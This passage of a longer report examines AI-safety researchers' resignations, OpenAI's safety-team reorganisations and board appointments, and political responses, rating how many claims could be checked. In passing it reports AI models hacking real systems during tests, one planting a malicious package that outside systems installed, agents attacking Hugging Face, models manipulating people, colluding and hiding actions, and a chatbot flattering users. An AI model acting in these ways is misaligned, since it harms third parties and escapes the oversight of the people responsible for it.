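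Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, left in October. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports his view that neither OpenAI, nor its competitors, nor the world in general was ready for the technology the company was trying to build. He did not expect OpenAI's leaders to find this controversial. OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who worked closely with Brundage, resigned soon afterwards. According to Futurism, she said that changes over the past year had unsettled her and that his exit had prompted her own. An observer should therefore not count the two departures as independent verdicts.

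Steven Adler, a safety lead who left OpenAI at the end of the year after four years there, criticised the whole industry. According to Fortune (2025), he called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble" and said no company had a solution to alignment. The second claim still held in September 2026, according to Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who said his company had no plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person).

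### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute

Leike's complaint that his team was short of computing power, or compute, is unusually easy to test because OpenAI had promised the team a specific share. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the new team four years for its work and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date". The pledge covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by then, so it would not grow as the company bought more chips.

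*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited people familiar with the team's work who said it never received the promised resources. According to Quartz's summary of the article, the team never came close to 20%, and OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. In another report, which OODA Loop summarised, a team member said OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the pledged amount. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

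Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on whether the team was supposed to get 20% each year for four years or 5% a year for four years. One of Kahn's sources said the company never made this clear. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and 300 units a year later. Under the first reading, the team should have had 20 units that year, or about 7% of the later total, and under the second, 5 units, or just under 2%. A share of 1–2% would fall far short of the first promise but might roughly satisfy the second. But few people who read the announcement in 2023 would have understood it the second way.

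The reports support Leike's complaint on either reading. Their main weakness is that they rely on unnamed sources, and different outlets may have spoken to the same few people. Collections of criticism have a similar problem. Two watchdog groups compiled *The OpenAI Files* from legal documents, media coverage and insider accounts (Fortune, 2025), and an allegation repeated across these may still come from only one source.

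John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who took charge of alignment work after Leike left, disagreed with Leike's general picture. When he left in August 2024, Schulman said that he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment. He may have been describing a period after the criticism had had some effect. OpenAI did not immediately reply when Quartz asked about the pledge. Its records of how it allocated chips would settle most of the dispute.

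### Sharma and Hitzig, February 2026

Landymore reported that Mrinank Sharma had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since it formed in early 2025. But Müller (2026) called him Anthropic's head of AI safety in the headline of *The world is in peril*, and The South First called him its safety lead. Anthropic thanked Sharma for his research but told CNN (2026) that he was neither the head of safety nor in charge of the company's broader safeguards. Sharma did not claim either role in his letter.

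The letter he posted as mrinank in *Why I Left Anthropic* is mostly gratitude and reflection. He lists what he worked on, including chatbots' tendency to flatter users and defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He writes that the world is in peril from a series of connected crises, including AI. His only criticism of Anthropic is that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", which he says he has also seen in himself and in society at large. He planned to write and perhaps study poetry.

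No one could check a complaint this vague. According to a footnote in the letter, he had set out the details in two internal documents, one on strengthening Anthropic's safety mission through transparency and accountability, but confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them. His vagueness may therefore be due as much to those agreements as to how much he knew.

The day after Sharma's announcement, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. The South First describes how the public linked the two events, although nobody had shown a connection. Later that month Anthropic dropped its conditional pledge to pause development. This could be an example of the pressure Sharma described, but his letter doesn't mention it, so the change doesn't confirm what he said.

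Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI the same Monday, made a more concrete argument in a New York Times essay. She had spent two years helping to guide safety policies and shape how the company built and priced its models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she did not object to advertising itself, since models are expensive to run. She worried that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive, and that advertisers could use this information to manipulate them. According to The Decoder, she compared OpenAI to Facebook, which had promised strong data protections and then weakened them.

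Hitzig also said that OpenAI was already tuning its products for engagement and had made the chatbot more flattering despite internal warnings. Some evidence supports this. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much, and later acknowledged that some testers had felt something was off before the release. ChatGPT did not yet carry advertisements, so this does not show that advertising was the cause. Hitzig also predicted that OpenAI's promises about advertising will erode, and it is too early to tell whether she is right.

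A dismissal that became public that week was harder to judge, because the relevant evidence would be in personnel files and private messages that outsiders cannot read. OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, after she opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with her firing, while Beiermeister called the accusation "absolutely false", CNN reported.

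### Jacob Coxon

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had studied mathematics, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after four of the six months that employees must work before any shares vest, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He criticized OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic, even though he still held OpenAI shares, which gave him a small financial reason to do the opposite. He also said he was leaving the industry.

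In his posts on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. Anthropic's staff had, he wrote, but they were racing to build superintelligence first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reports more of the thread in Turkish, including Coxon's claim that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound reasonable in the press and admit their fears in private. He was hopeful that American companies could agree to slow down together, but thought that preventing a global race might take something as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

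Coxon's interviews were milder about Anthropic. He told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety. He also said that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people to justify pushing ahead. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he told WIRED that, of his two employers, Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player". He called its safety efforts sincere in a Wall Street Journal interview, summarised in Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He added that no company could develop AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, and that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

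His accusation that neither company was acting responsibly is consistent with these interviews only if he considers joining the race irresponsible in itself. Someone who read only the accusation could easily have thought that Anthropic had broken its own safety rules.

His easiest claim to check in the thread was that people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic quickly supported him. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are. He said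 companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Their agreement is strong evidence because neither man had a resignation to justify. However, both work on AI safety, which attracts people who think AI is dangerous, and neither can speak for OpenAI's staff. Hubinger's estimate covers the ten years to 2036, while Coxon's phrase refers to the few years left before 2030. The Indian Express (2026) soon confused the two claims, attributing Hubinger's figure to Coxon and giving it as Coxon's reason for quitting.

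Coxon's suggestion that leaders hide their fears has held up less well. Amodei had warned repeatedly about uncontrolled AI, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all publicly said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Concern about this risk was also common outside the leading companies. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher saw a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. According to Fortune (2026), people more senior than Coxon had said much the same as he did at least four times since 2023.

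*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that neither company immediately answered questions. Anthropic later told WIRED that it had consistently acknowledged both the benefits and the dangers of AI. It has also argued for legally enforceable ways for competitors to coordinate. Anthropic did not dispute any of Coxon's facts in this reply, and its position is close to the remedy he proposes.

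The day after Coxon resigned, Anthropic published a document that bears on whether it was cutting corners. Gonzales describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that staff had mistakenly connected to the open internet. In one, a model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation, admitting that it had been too sure the models believed they were in a simulation. The misconfigured tests were a lapse, though not necessarily a decision to put speed before safety. They also show that Coxon's reassurance is weak evidence, because a pretraining researcher with four months at the company would have had no particular reason to know how its cybersecurity tests were set up.

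### Benton, Engels and Chughtai

Three safety researchers published their own explanations within a week of Coxon's. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier. Benton (2026) says in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that Coxon's resignation made him want to explain himself sooner than planned. Josh Engels had left Google DeepMind in August too. So Coxon's post affected when they spoke but can't have caused them to leave.

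Benton argued that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and said that many of his former colleagues were terrified by the systems they were building. He vouched that Hubinger, his former manager, meant what he said about extinction. The incidents Benton cited are well documented. METR, which he was about to join, found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. He also said that Anthropic's models had socially engineered people, or tricked them into helping, and linked to the company's own assessment. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck.

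Benton's warning that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing has some indirect support. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August, while reviewing transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. If Anthropic could miss such an event for months, outsiders had little chance of noticing it. But a single model breaking into a system during a test is far less serious than the loss of control Benton fears.

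Engels said he left because the stakes were so high. He saw "a terrifying chance" of immense harm from AI within five years but gave no probability. The Free Press Journal reports that he pointed to models colluding, hacking into companies, hiding their actions and manipulating people. He did not think the individual incidents were especially dangerous, but he thought they showed that current models were not aligned enough to be trusted to build their successors.

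Bilal Chughtai, who worked on the same problems at DeepMind, wrote that humanity might be running out of time. He had entered the field in early 2022 and found the progress since then staggering, while researchers still knew very little about how to make AI systems' goals reliably match what people want. He called for companies to slow down, be more open and coordinate.

In these statements, Engels and Chughtai warned about the industry. Neither accused DeepMind of anything specific, and both drew on incidents at other companies. Some industry leaders shared their call to slow down. Amodei published an essay urging a slowdown that same weekend, and Altman and Elon Musk reportedly endorsed it.

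### Zarkesh and McCoy

The letter Shaya Zarkesh published on 26 November 2026 is more critical of Anthropic itself. Zarkesh joined in October 2024 and left partly because of doubts that the company's existence made the world better off. Zarkesh argues that Anthropic's good intentions have become a reason to compromise, because people who believe their company is the most responsible will find it easy to justify whatever keeps it ahead. According to the letter, they also have an incentive to think badly of competitors, since trusting a rival more would weaken the case for racing against it.

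Zarkesh gives two examples of safety policies that Anthropic dropped. One was its commitment to pause unilaterally. The other was its decision to stop offering zero data retention, an arrangement under which an AI company keeps no record of what a customer's users type or what the model answers. Such records can help a company spot misuse. Both changes are public. Zarkesh's claim that competition caused them is an interpretation, though Zarkesh, a former research infrastructure lead, could have heard the internal arguments.

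In the letter, Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with bringing in external evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from improving models to safety work. Critics who volunteer evidence against their own case are more believable. But some of the criticism took shape only after Zarkesh left, during hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media, so the letter is not purely a report of what Zarkesh saw inside Anthropic.

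OpenAI published figures on its models' perplexity, which measures how well they predict text, as a possible basis for an agreement to slow down. Zarkesh called this an olive branch but worried that Anthropic would find it hard to trust a competitor, especially since almost any scheme is open to reasonable objections. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure was easy to game. His offer counts somewhat against Zarkesh's fear, but his objection could be sound science, self-interest or both, which is the difficulty the letter had described.

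Vie McCoy resigned from OpenAI the same day. The Intellectualist reproduces the post, in which McCoy suspects that humanity is on track for "permanent human disempowerment" and says they had begun to feel that their work at OpenAI was no longer helping to prevent it. McCoy imagines people surviving under benevolent machines, like animals in a zoo. The published part of the statement contains no allegation about OpenAI's conduct.

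### How many claims could anyone check?

The 16 main cases, which leave out Adler, Campbell, Schulman and Beiermeister, contain about 30 distinct claims. Another reader might divide a long letter into more or fewer claims.

| Kind of claim | Total | Confirmed | Partly supported | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual allegations | 13 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Judgements of culture | 9 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Forecasts | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

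The confirmed allegations are that Google blocked Gebru's paper, that OpenAI threatened Kokotajlo's shares, that Microsoft tested GPT-4 without approval, that senior AI researchers fear extinction, that AI agents carried out the attacks Benton cited, and that Anthropic made the two policy changes in Zarkesh's letter. Amodei, Leike and Hitzig each made an allegation that is partly supported. Whether Google fired Gebru, why it dismissed Mitchell and how exposed OpenAI's models were to theft remain unresolved.

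Ten of the 13 factual allegations therefore have at least some support, and later evidence has refuted none. But several of the confirmed claims repeated what the public could already have known, which makes the record less impressive. Only the claims about Gebru's paper, Kokotajlo's shares and the test in India revealed something new about what a company had done, and all three date from 2020 or 2024. Staff who left in 2026 mostly interpreted known events.

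Judgements about a company's culture are harder to confirm because there is no agreed standard for a responsible company. Two have partial support. Coxon's account of why Anthropic keeps racing and Benton's view that competition leads companies to neglect safety both fit what Marks said about commercial pressure. A company could make other judgements easier to test by publishing the results of anonymous staff surveys or how often it overrules its safety staff.

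None of the forecasts has come due. Seven are pessimistic and one, Sutskever's, is optimistic. Coxon's has the earliest date, the end of 2027, but he said only that things "could" be out of control by then, so he won't be proved wrong if they aren't. A forecast with a probability would be more useful, especially if the same person made many of them. Hubinger's 10% can't be scored on its own either, since he thinks the world will most likely survive until 2036.

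### Who is missing from the record

Journalists in effect selected these cases by covering them, and they are more likely to report an allegation they can support. Some false allegations must have gone unreported. The lack of refuted claims in the table is therefore weak evidence of how often departing employees in general are right. Confidentiality biases the record in the other direction, because the people with the most specific evidence may face the greatest legal risk in disclosing it.

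Most people who leave explain little or nothing. In the week that Sharma and Hitzig resigned, two co-founders of Musk's xAI left within 24 hours of each other, and at least five other employees had announced their departures in the preceding week. CNN could not establish why the co-founders left. Musk said the company had reorganised to grow faster and had parted ways with some people.

People who stay are even less visible. Hubinger and Marks share much of Coxon's alarm but concluded that they could do more good inside. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers, signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. A count of resignations would exclude almost all of them. Others presumably stay because they think their company is handling the risks well, but they have little reason to announce it, and news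 outlets have little reason to report it.

Staff who stay and staff who leave both have a motive to believe what suits them. Zarkesh wrote of recognising the full extent of this bias only after leaving, having worked among intelligent, well-meaning people who shared it. Someone who has given up a career and a fortune may be just as reluctant to decide that leaving was unnecessary. It would be best to compare leavers and stayers who did the same job at the same time and saw the same documents, but companies rarely let outsiders do this.

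## Safety appointments, team closures and moves between employers

Employees who resign in public give their own reasons, but it is the company that explains hires and reorganisations, sometimes only after a journalist asks. Most of the documented cases come from OpenAI. The longest involves a senior safety job that three people have held since 2023 and that was vacant for about ten months.

### OpenAI's head of preparedness

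OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to work out whether its models could cause a catastrophe and how to prevent one. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, was the team's first head. That December the company published its first Preparedness Framework, which limited the development and release of models according to their level of risk. It also created the Safety Advisory Group, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies.

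In July 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry to research on AI reasoning without announcing it. Obsolete quotes a former senior employee who found the move particularly alarming because Mądry had been the only person in a safety job "who was empowered at all". His replacement, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stayed about eight months. In April 2025 he revealed on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become an intern on a healthcare team at OpenAI to get back to writing code. His move doesn't sound like a protest, but OpenAI named no successor. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by long-serving employee Sandhini Agarwal, now handled all governance and that several teams shared the preparedness work.

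OpenAI advertised the job again in December 2025, with base pay of up to $555,000. The new head would lead the technical strategy behind the framework and put it into practice, according to Capacity's *Sam Altman creates OpenAI’s ‘head of preparedness’ role to tackle AI risks* (2026). O'Brien's article in The Verge, *Sam Altman is hiring someone to worry about the dangers of AI*, captioned its picture "ISO corporate scapegoat" (ISO means "in search of"). Capacity treated the position as new, as did The Hans India's *OpenAI Appoints Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness*, although the latter names Mądry as the previous holder. Readers of this coverage could easily have mistaken the filling of an existing post for a new commitment.

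OpenAI chose Dylan Scandinaro for the job in February 2026. He had spent nine months on Anthropic's technical staff and, before that, nearly three years as a product manager at Google DeepMind, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*. Altman called him by far the best candidate he had met and said he would "sleep better tonight". The Hans India concluded that safety was becoming just as critical as innovation. Tang (2026), in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*, saw the hire as another episode in the companies' war for talent. OpenAI also had a practical need for someone, since it had recently rated a new coding model "high" for cybersecurity risk, as The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* points out.

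The $555,000 salary made headlines, but it is poor evidence of commitment. OpenAI's annual revenue was $24 billion at the end of 2025, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), so the company took in that much about every 12 minutes. The job's authority matters more. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves launch decisions to the company's leadership, so a head of preparedness could influence what the leadership knew about a model but could not stop a launch alone. Altman promised to work with Scandinaro "very closely" on changes across the whole company. Such access to the chief executive can be very useful, but he can withdraw it whenever he wants.

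### The dispute over the Preparedness team

Scandinaro had been in the job for about five months when OpenAI reorganised its safety teams in July 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put them under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems in place of Johannes Heidecke, who was leaving. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

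In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Senior staff in other teams had taken over its work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, noted that nobody appeared to have lost a job but objected that no single team now had a complete view of the risks.

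"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Scandinaro now concentrates on self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors. Constantin added the denial to the article and admitted that The Next Web should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

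In both accounts, specialists divide the work by subject. The main difference is whether they still form a team. For safety, the important question is whether anybody combines their findings. For example, a model that is only moderately good at biology and hacking might still be dangerous to a laboratory that someone wanted to break into. Jain could combine the findings, but is also responsible for the rest of OpenAI's safety systems.

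The timing made the story worse for OpenAI. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* put the Hugging Face attack and a wave of executive departures directly under its headline. But a company might also reorganise a team because it had just failed to prevent something, so the timing alone doesn't show whether OpenAI cared less about catastrophic risks after July or was trying to fix a problem.

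The first version of the story also reached a database meant for policymakers, the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The monitor's entry, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that states the closure as fact. The page warns that its contents are not the OECD's official views, but anyone counting incidents in the database could still include a reorganisation whose nature is disputed.

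### Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI had already closed three other teams with safety-related names. The Superalignment team was planned to run for four years but closed after ten months, when both its leaders left.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared the company and the rest of the world were for AGI. ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* reports that OpenAI disbanded the team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, and divided its staff among other teams.

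A month earlier, Altman had announced a Mission Alignment team, led by Joshua Achiam, to promote the company's aim of making AGI benefit everyone. The team lasted about 16 months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in early 2026 that OpenAI had transferred all seven employees and made Achiam its "chief futurist". Platformer's columnist discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic. By August Achiam had left OpenAI too.

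These closures are weaker evidence than they appear when listed together. Superalignment and AGI Readiness closed as their leaders left, so anyone who counts both the resignation and the closure is counting one event twice. The teams also did very different work. Superalignment did technical research on frontier risk, and losing it could directly affect whether OpenAI can control a future model. The work of the seven people who promoted the company's mission was much less directly connected to whether a model is safe to release.

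### Is safety work integrated or diluted?

Since 2024, OpenAI has explained its reorganisations in much the same way, saying that safety belongs with the people who build the models. In a July 2026 memo, Mark Chen gave a further reason, writing that faster training and more frequent releases had made safety work harder than ever to coordinate. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) also quotes him as saying that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

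Critics think spreading out safety work leaves nobody in charge of it. A former employee told Obsolete in 2025 that information about safety procedures was so divided up that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised or who was supposed to be carrying it out. ETV Bharat reports that some current employees saw the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability.

If Chen is right, safety staff should now see each model earlier in its training, and OpenAI should be able to name features or training runs that they changed. If the critics are right, safety staff should lose more arguments than before, because they report to managers who are also responsible for research progress. OpenAI could publish how often its leadership rejected the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations before and after July 2026, how many days its staff spent testing each model, and who has to sign off when a risk falls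 under two subjects. It could also publish the advisory group's members, whom the April 2025 framework did not list.

The public evidence so far is mixed. Candela's exit became public in the same week that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. The Financial Times had just reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, although the company told Obsolete that its practices were still "really rigorous". These events fit the critics' view of the 2025 reorganisation.

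After the 2026 reorganisation, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This counts in OpenAI's favour, since a company that had sidelined its safety staff would be less likely to hold back a model. But the decision came two months after the Hugging Face attack, when a failed launch would have been unusually embarrassing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described a required safety review at each stage between research and public release. It said the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's conclusions, so the group's role in an ordinary launch is still unclear.

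### What OpenAI's board and Anthropic's trust can decide

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. Fortune (2024) observed that he would lead a new team with the same task as the one he had dismantled weeks before. In June the board added Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency. OpenAI (2024) said the appointment reflected its commitment to safety and security. But Nakasone's field is cybersecurity, so his appointment was better evidence of a commitment to protecting OpenAI's systems from attackers than of a commitment to alignment.

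Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies how to make AI models robust, was a closer match. OpenAI said he would bring expertise in safety and alignment. In September 2024 Kolter became the committee's chair and Altman left the committee. This removed the most obvious objection to it, though OpenAI would not tell Obsolete why Altman had stepped down. The committee also started with five senior employees, including Mądry and John Schulman. By April 2025 three of the five had left the company or changed jobs.

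Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, writes that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model. OpenAI's framework gives it only oversight of the leadership's decisions. The committee can delay a launch, so both descriptions can be accurate if it doesn't have to approve each one. Its power would then depend on how much its members find out in time and how willing they are to delay a launch. Сизов adds that Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's security incidents.

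The committee's best-known recruit is Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), he joined the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, specified that he is a director of the foundation but only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

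In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

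People drew conclusions from the appointment anyway. The headline of Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* presents the statement as a criticism of the company, though the article also quotes the disclaimer. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli* interpreted the appointment as a signal to the outside world and contrasted it with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that week.

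Christiano's appointment is somewhat better evidence than most that a company takes safety seriously. He announced a 15% chance of catastrophe on his first day, and a company that only wanted to improve its image would probably have preferred a director who didn't. OpenAI also took a risk, because he could embarrass it badly by resigning in protest, and a careless company would have more to fear from that than a careful one. But he is only one member of the committee, and outsiders don't know how often it disagrees with the company.

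*AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) reported that members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can dismiss directors who fail to uphold its mission, but added that it was not clear how this would work in practice. Recent trustees include Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, who joined in June 2025, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, who joined in January 2026. The trust's power is over who governs Anthropic, so its members could respond to a reckless launch by replacing directors, but that would probably take too long to prevent the launch.

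### Three ways to interpret a move

When safety staff change employers, observers can see any such move as a judgment on the old employer, an endorsement of the new one, or a possible conflict of interest.

| Move | Verdict on the old employer | Endorsement of the new one | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI to Anthropic, 2024 | OpenAI would not support his research | Anthropic would | His criticism helped his next employer |
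| Dylan Scandinaro, Anthropic to OpenAI, 2026 | He could do more good elsewhere | OpenAI would let him change things | He took a senior, well-paid job at a rival |
| Joe Benton, Anthropic to METR, 2026 | Safety work inside the company was not enough | Outside scrutiny would achieve more | He could end up assessing former colleagues |
| Paul Christiano, government adviser to OpenAI's board, 2026 | Government alone could do too little | OpenAI might improve | His agency evaluates OpenAI's models |

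The evidence favours the verdict in Leike's case. He said what was wrong at OpenAI, and Lazzaro notes that his new job sounded almost identical to the old one, so the main change was his employer. John Schulman also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic that August, but he praised OpenAI's support for alignment. By February 2025 he had left Anthropic and joined Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Anyone who saw his first move as an endorsement of Anthropic would have had to reconsider within six months.

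Scandinaro's public statement was about the risks of AI and the lack of time, and contained no complaint about Anthropic. Going from the technical staff to the head of a function is also reason enough for most people to change jobs. His move is therefore little evidence against Anthropic. It may be some evidence in OpenAI's favor, although, like any recruit, he had not yet seen the company from inside.

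Moves to METR raise a different problem, conflicts of interest. Benton and Josh Engels, who came from Google DeepMind, know how the companies work, which makes them better evaluators. They may also have friends at those companies, own shares in them or hold old grievances. Evaluators who hope to work for a company have a reason to go easy on it. OpenAI chose METR as one of its four outside assessors in November 2026, and the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

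People who leave for an evaluator also give up access. The METR-led team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on OpenAI's premises and so much material that it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement the researchers considered worse than their own. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) raises this among several doubts, and also objects that OpenAI can, in many cases, approve the members of assessment teams and choose which employees they interview. Mother Jones discloses its own conflict of interest, which is that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

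Christiano has kept his government job as a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he had worked on evaluating frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This addresses the most serious conflict of interest, but the government can no longer use one of the field's leading experts for the work he knows best. Observers who count his appointment as a gain for safety at OpenAI should also take into account the loss to the agency.

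### Safety as a recruiting advantage

Lazzaro took Leike's move as a sign that a company's commitment to safety might be becoming a factor in the competition for staff, alongside pay and access to chips. Experienced AI researchers could already command packages worth as much as $10 million, and Leike had changed companies to do basically the same work. Researchers who worry about AI want an employer that will use their work, and engineers may fear being blamed if a reckless employer causes harm. Lazzaro thought Anthropic had gained the most from this, and that government agencies unable to match private salaries might also recruit by appealing to safety.

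The evidence is mostly individual cases, and it is mixed. Coxon also chose Anthropic for its reputation, but he left after four months. Scandinaro left Anthropic for a competitor. His case suggests that a reputation for safety can make a company's staff more attractive to competitors, who may want some of that reputation for themselves. The reputation may also attract customers. A Bloomberg analyst quoted by Tang said that Anthropic's work on guardrails had helped it sell to businesses. Retention rates would test the argument better than the moves of a few well-known people.

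If the argument is right, companies have a reason both to improve their safety work and to make symbolic appointments. Which is more profitable depends largely on how many candidates can tell the difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 good researchers will join a company only if they believe it is careful, and that each is worth $1 million to it. Real reforms cost $30 million and convince all 100, for a net gain of $70 million. A famous but powerless head of safety costs $1 million. If 20% of the candidates recognize that the appointment is symbolic, the company gains $79 million, more than it would from reform. If 40% do, it gains $59 million, which is less. The break-even point is 29%.

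Safety researchers may well be above that point, because many of them have friends inside the companies and can ask who wins arguments there. Engineers from other fields know fewer people to ask, and the public knows almost nobody. A symbolic appointment should therefore persuade newspaper readers more than the specialists a company most needs. Non-disparagement agreements reduce this difference, because former employees who have signed one cannot safely warn the next candidate.

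## How lawmakers and governments have responded to resignations

Departures from AI companies have twice drawn a large response from American politicians, in the summer of 2024 and in September 2026. In 2024, senators mainly wanted to know what the resignations revealed about OpenAI. In 2026, most politicians treated Jacob Coxon's resignation as a warning about AI in general, or as a reason to pass bills they had already written.

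### The senators' letter to OpenAI, July 2024

On 22 July 2024, two months after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, five senators wrote to Sam Altman about the company's safety and employment practices. They were Democrats Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch and Mark Warner, and independent Angus King. The letter's first footnote lists five news reports as sources (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). One was about the two resignations, and the others covered matters such as whistleblowers' complaints and a hack of the company.

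Five of the twelve questions came from what departing staff had disclosed or complained about. The senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its pledge of 20% of its computing power for safety and, if not, what share safety research was getting. They asked it to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to drop any other terms that could punish critics, such as a power to exclude them from share sales it arranged for staff. The last two of the five were about how employees could raise concerns and whether OpenAI gave its own whistleblowers the protections it required its suppliers to give theirs. The remaining seven dealt with security, outside testing, the monitoring of released models and earlier promises to the White House.

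Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), he said that OpenAI would keep the 20% promise over multiple years and would not enforce non-disparagement agreements, except where the company and the employee had each promised not to criticise the other.

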